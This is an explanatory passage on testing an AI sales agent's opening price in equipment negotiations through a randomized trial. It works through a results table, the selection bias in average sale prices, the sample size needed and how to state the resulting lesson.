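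Before each negotiation in the trial, a random draw sets the agent's opening price at 5% or 15% above target. The program records every negotiation, including those that end without a sale. If the agent often meets the same dealers, it should keep its opening price for each dealer fixed for a whole quarter, because a dealer who sees the price change will wait for the lower one.

The owner has to supply one more number: what the machine is worth unsold, for example at auction. A failed deal then has a gain of zero, and a completed one gains the price minus that value. Suppose the target is $10,000 and the trial gives these results:

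| | Open 5% above target | Open 15% above target |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 20 | 20 |
| Sales | 18 | 13 |
| Average price when sold | $10,200 | $10,600 |
| Average gain per negotiation if an unsold machine is worth $9,000 | $1,080 | $1,040 |
| Average gain per negotiation if an unsold machine is worth $9,500 | $630 | $715 |

Completed sales average $400 more with the higher opening, but that difference could arise even if no buyer paid more. If the higher opening drove away five buyers who would have paid $9,160 on average, the remaining 13 would average $10,600. Losing those five sales is worthwhile only if an unsold machine is worth more than $9,160.

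Twenty negotiations at each opening are too few. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a difference between closing 90% and 65% of deals takes about 40 at each opening. An agent with ten negotiations a year would need eight years to complete those 80. Its builder could pool results from several similar dealers, recording who they were, or first test the narrower claim that dealers still make a counteroffer after a high opening.

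An experienced equipment trader can help decide whether the trial is worth running by estimating how often a high opening price drives dealers away. This estimate is only a starting point. If the trial favors the higher opening price, the builder should promote a lesson that states when it applies: "With dealers of this kind, open 15% above target when the owner can afford to lose the sale."
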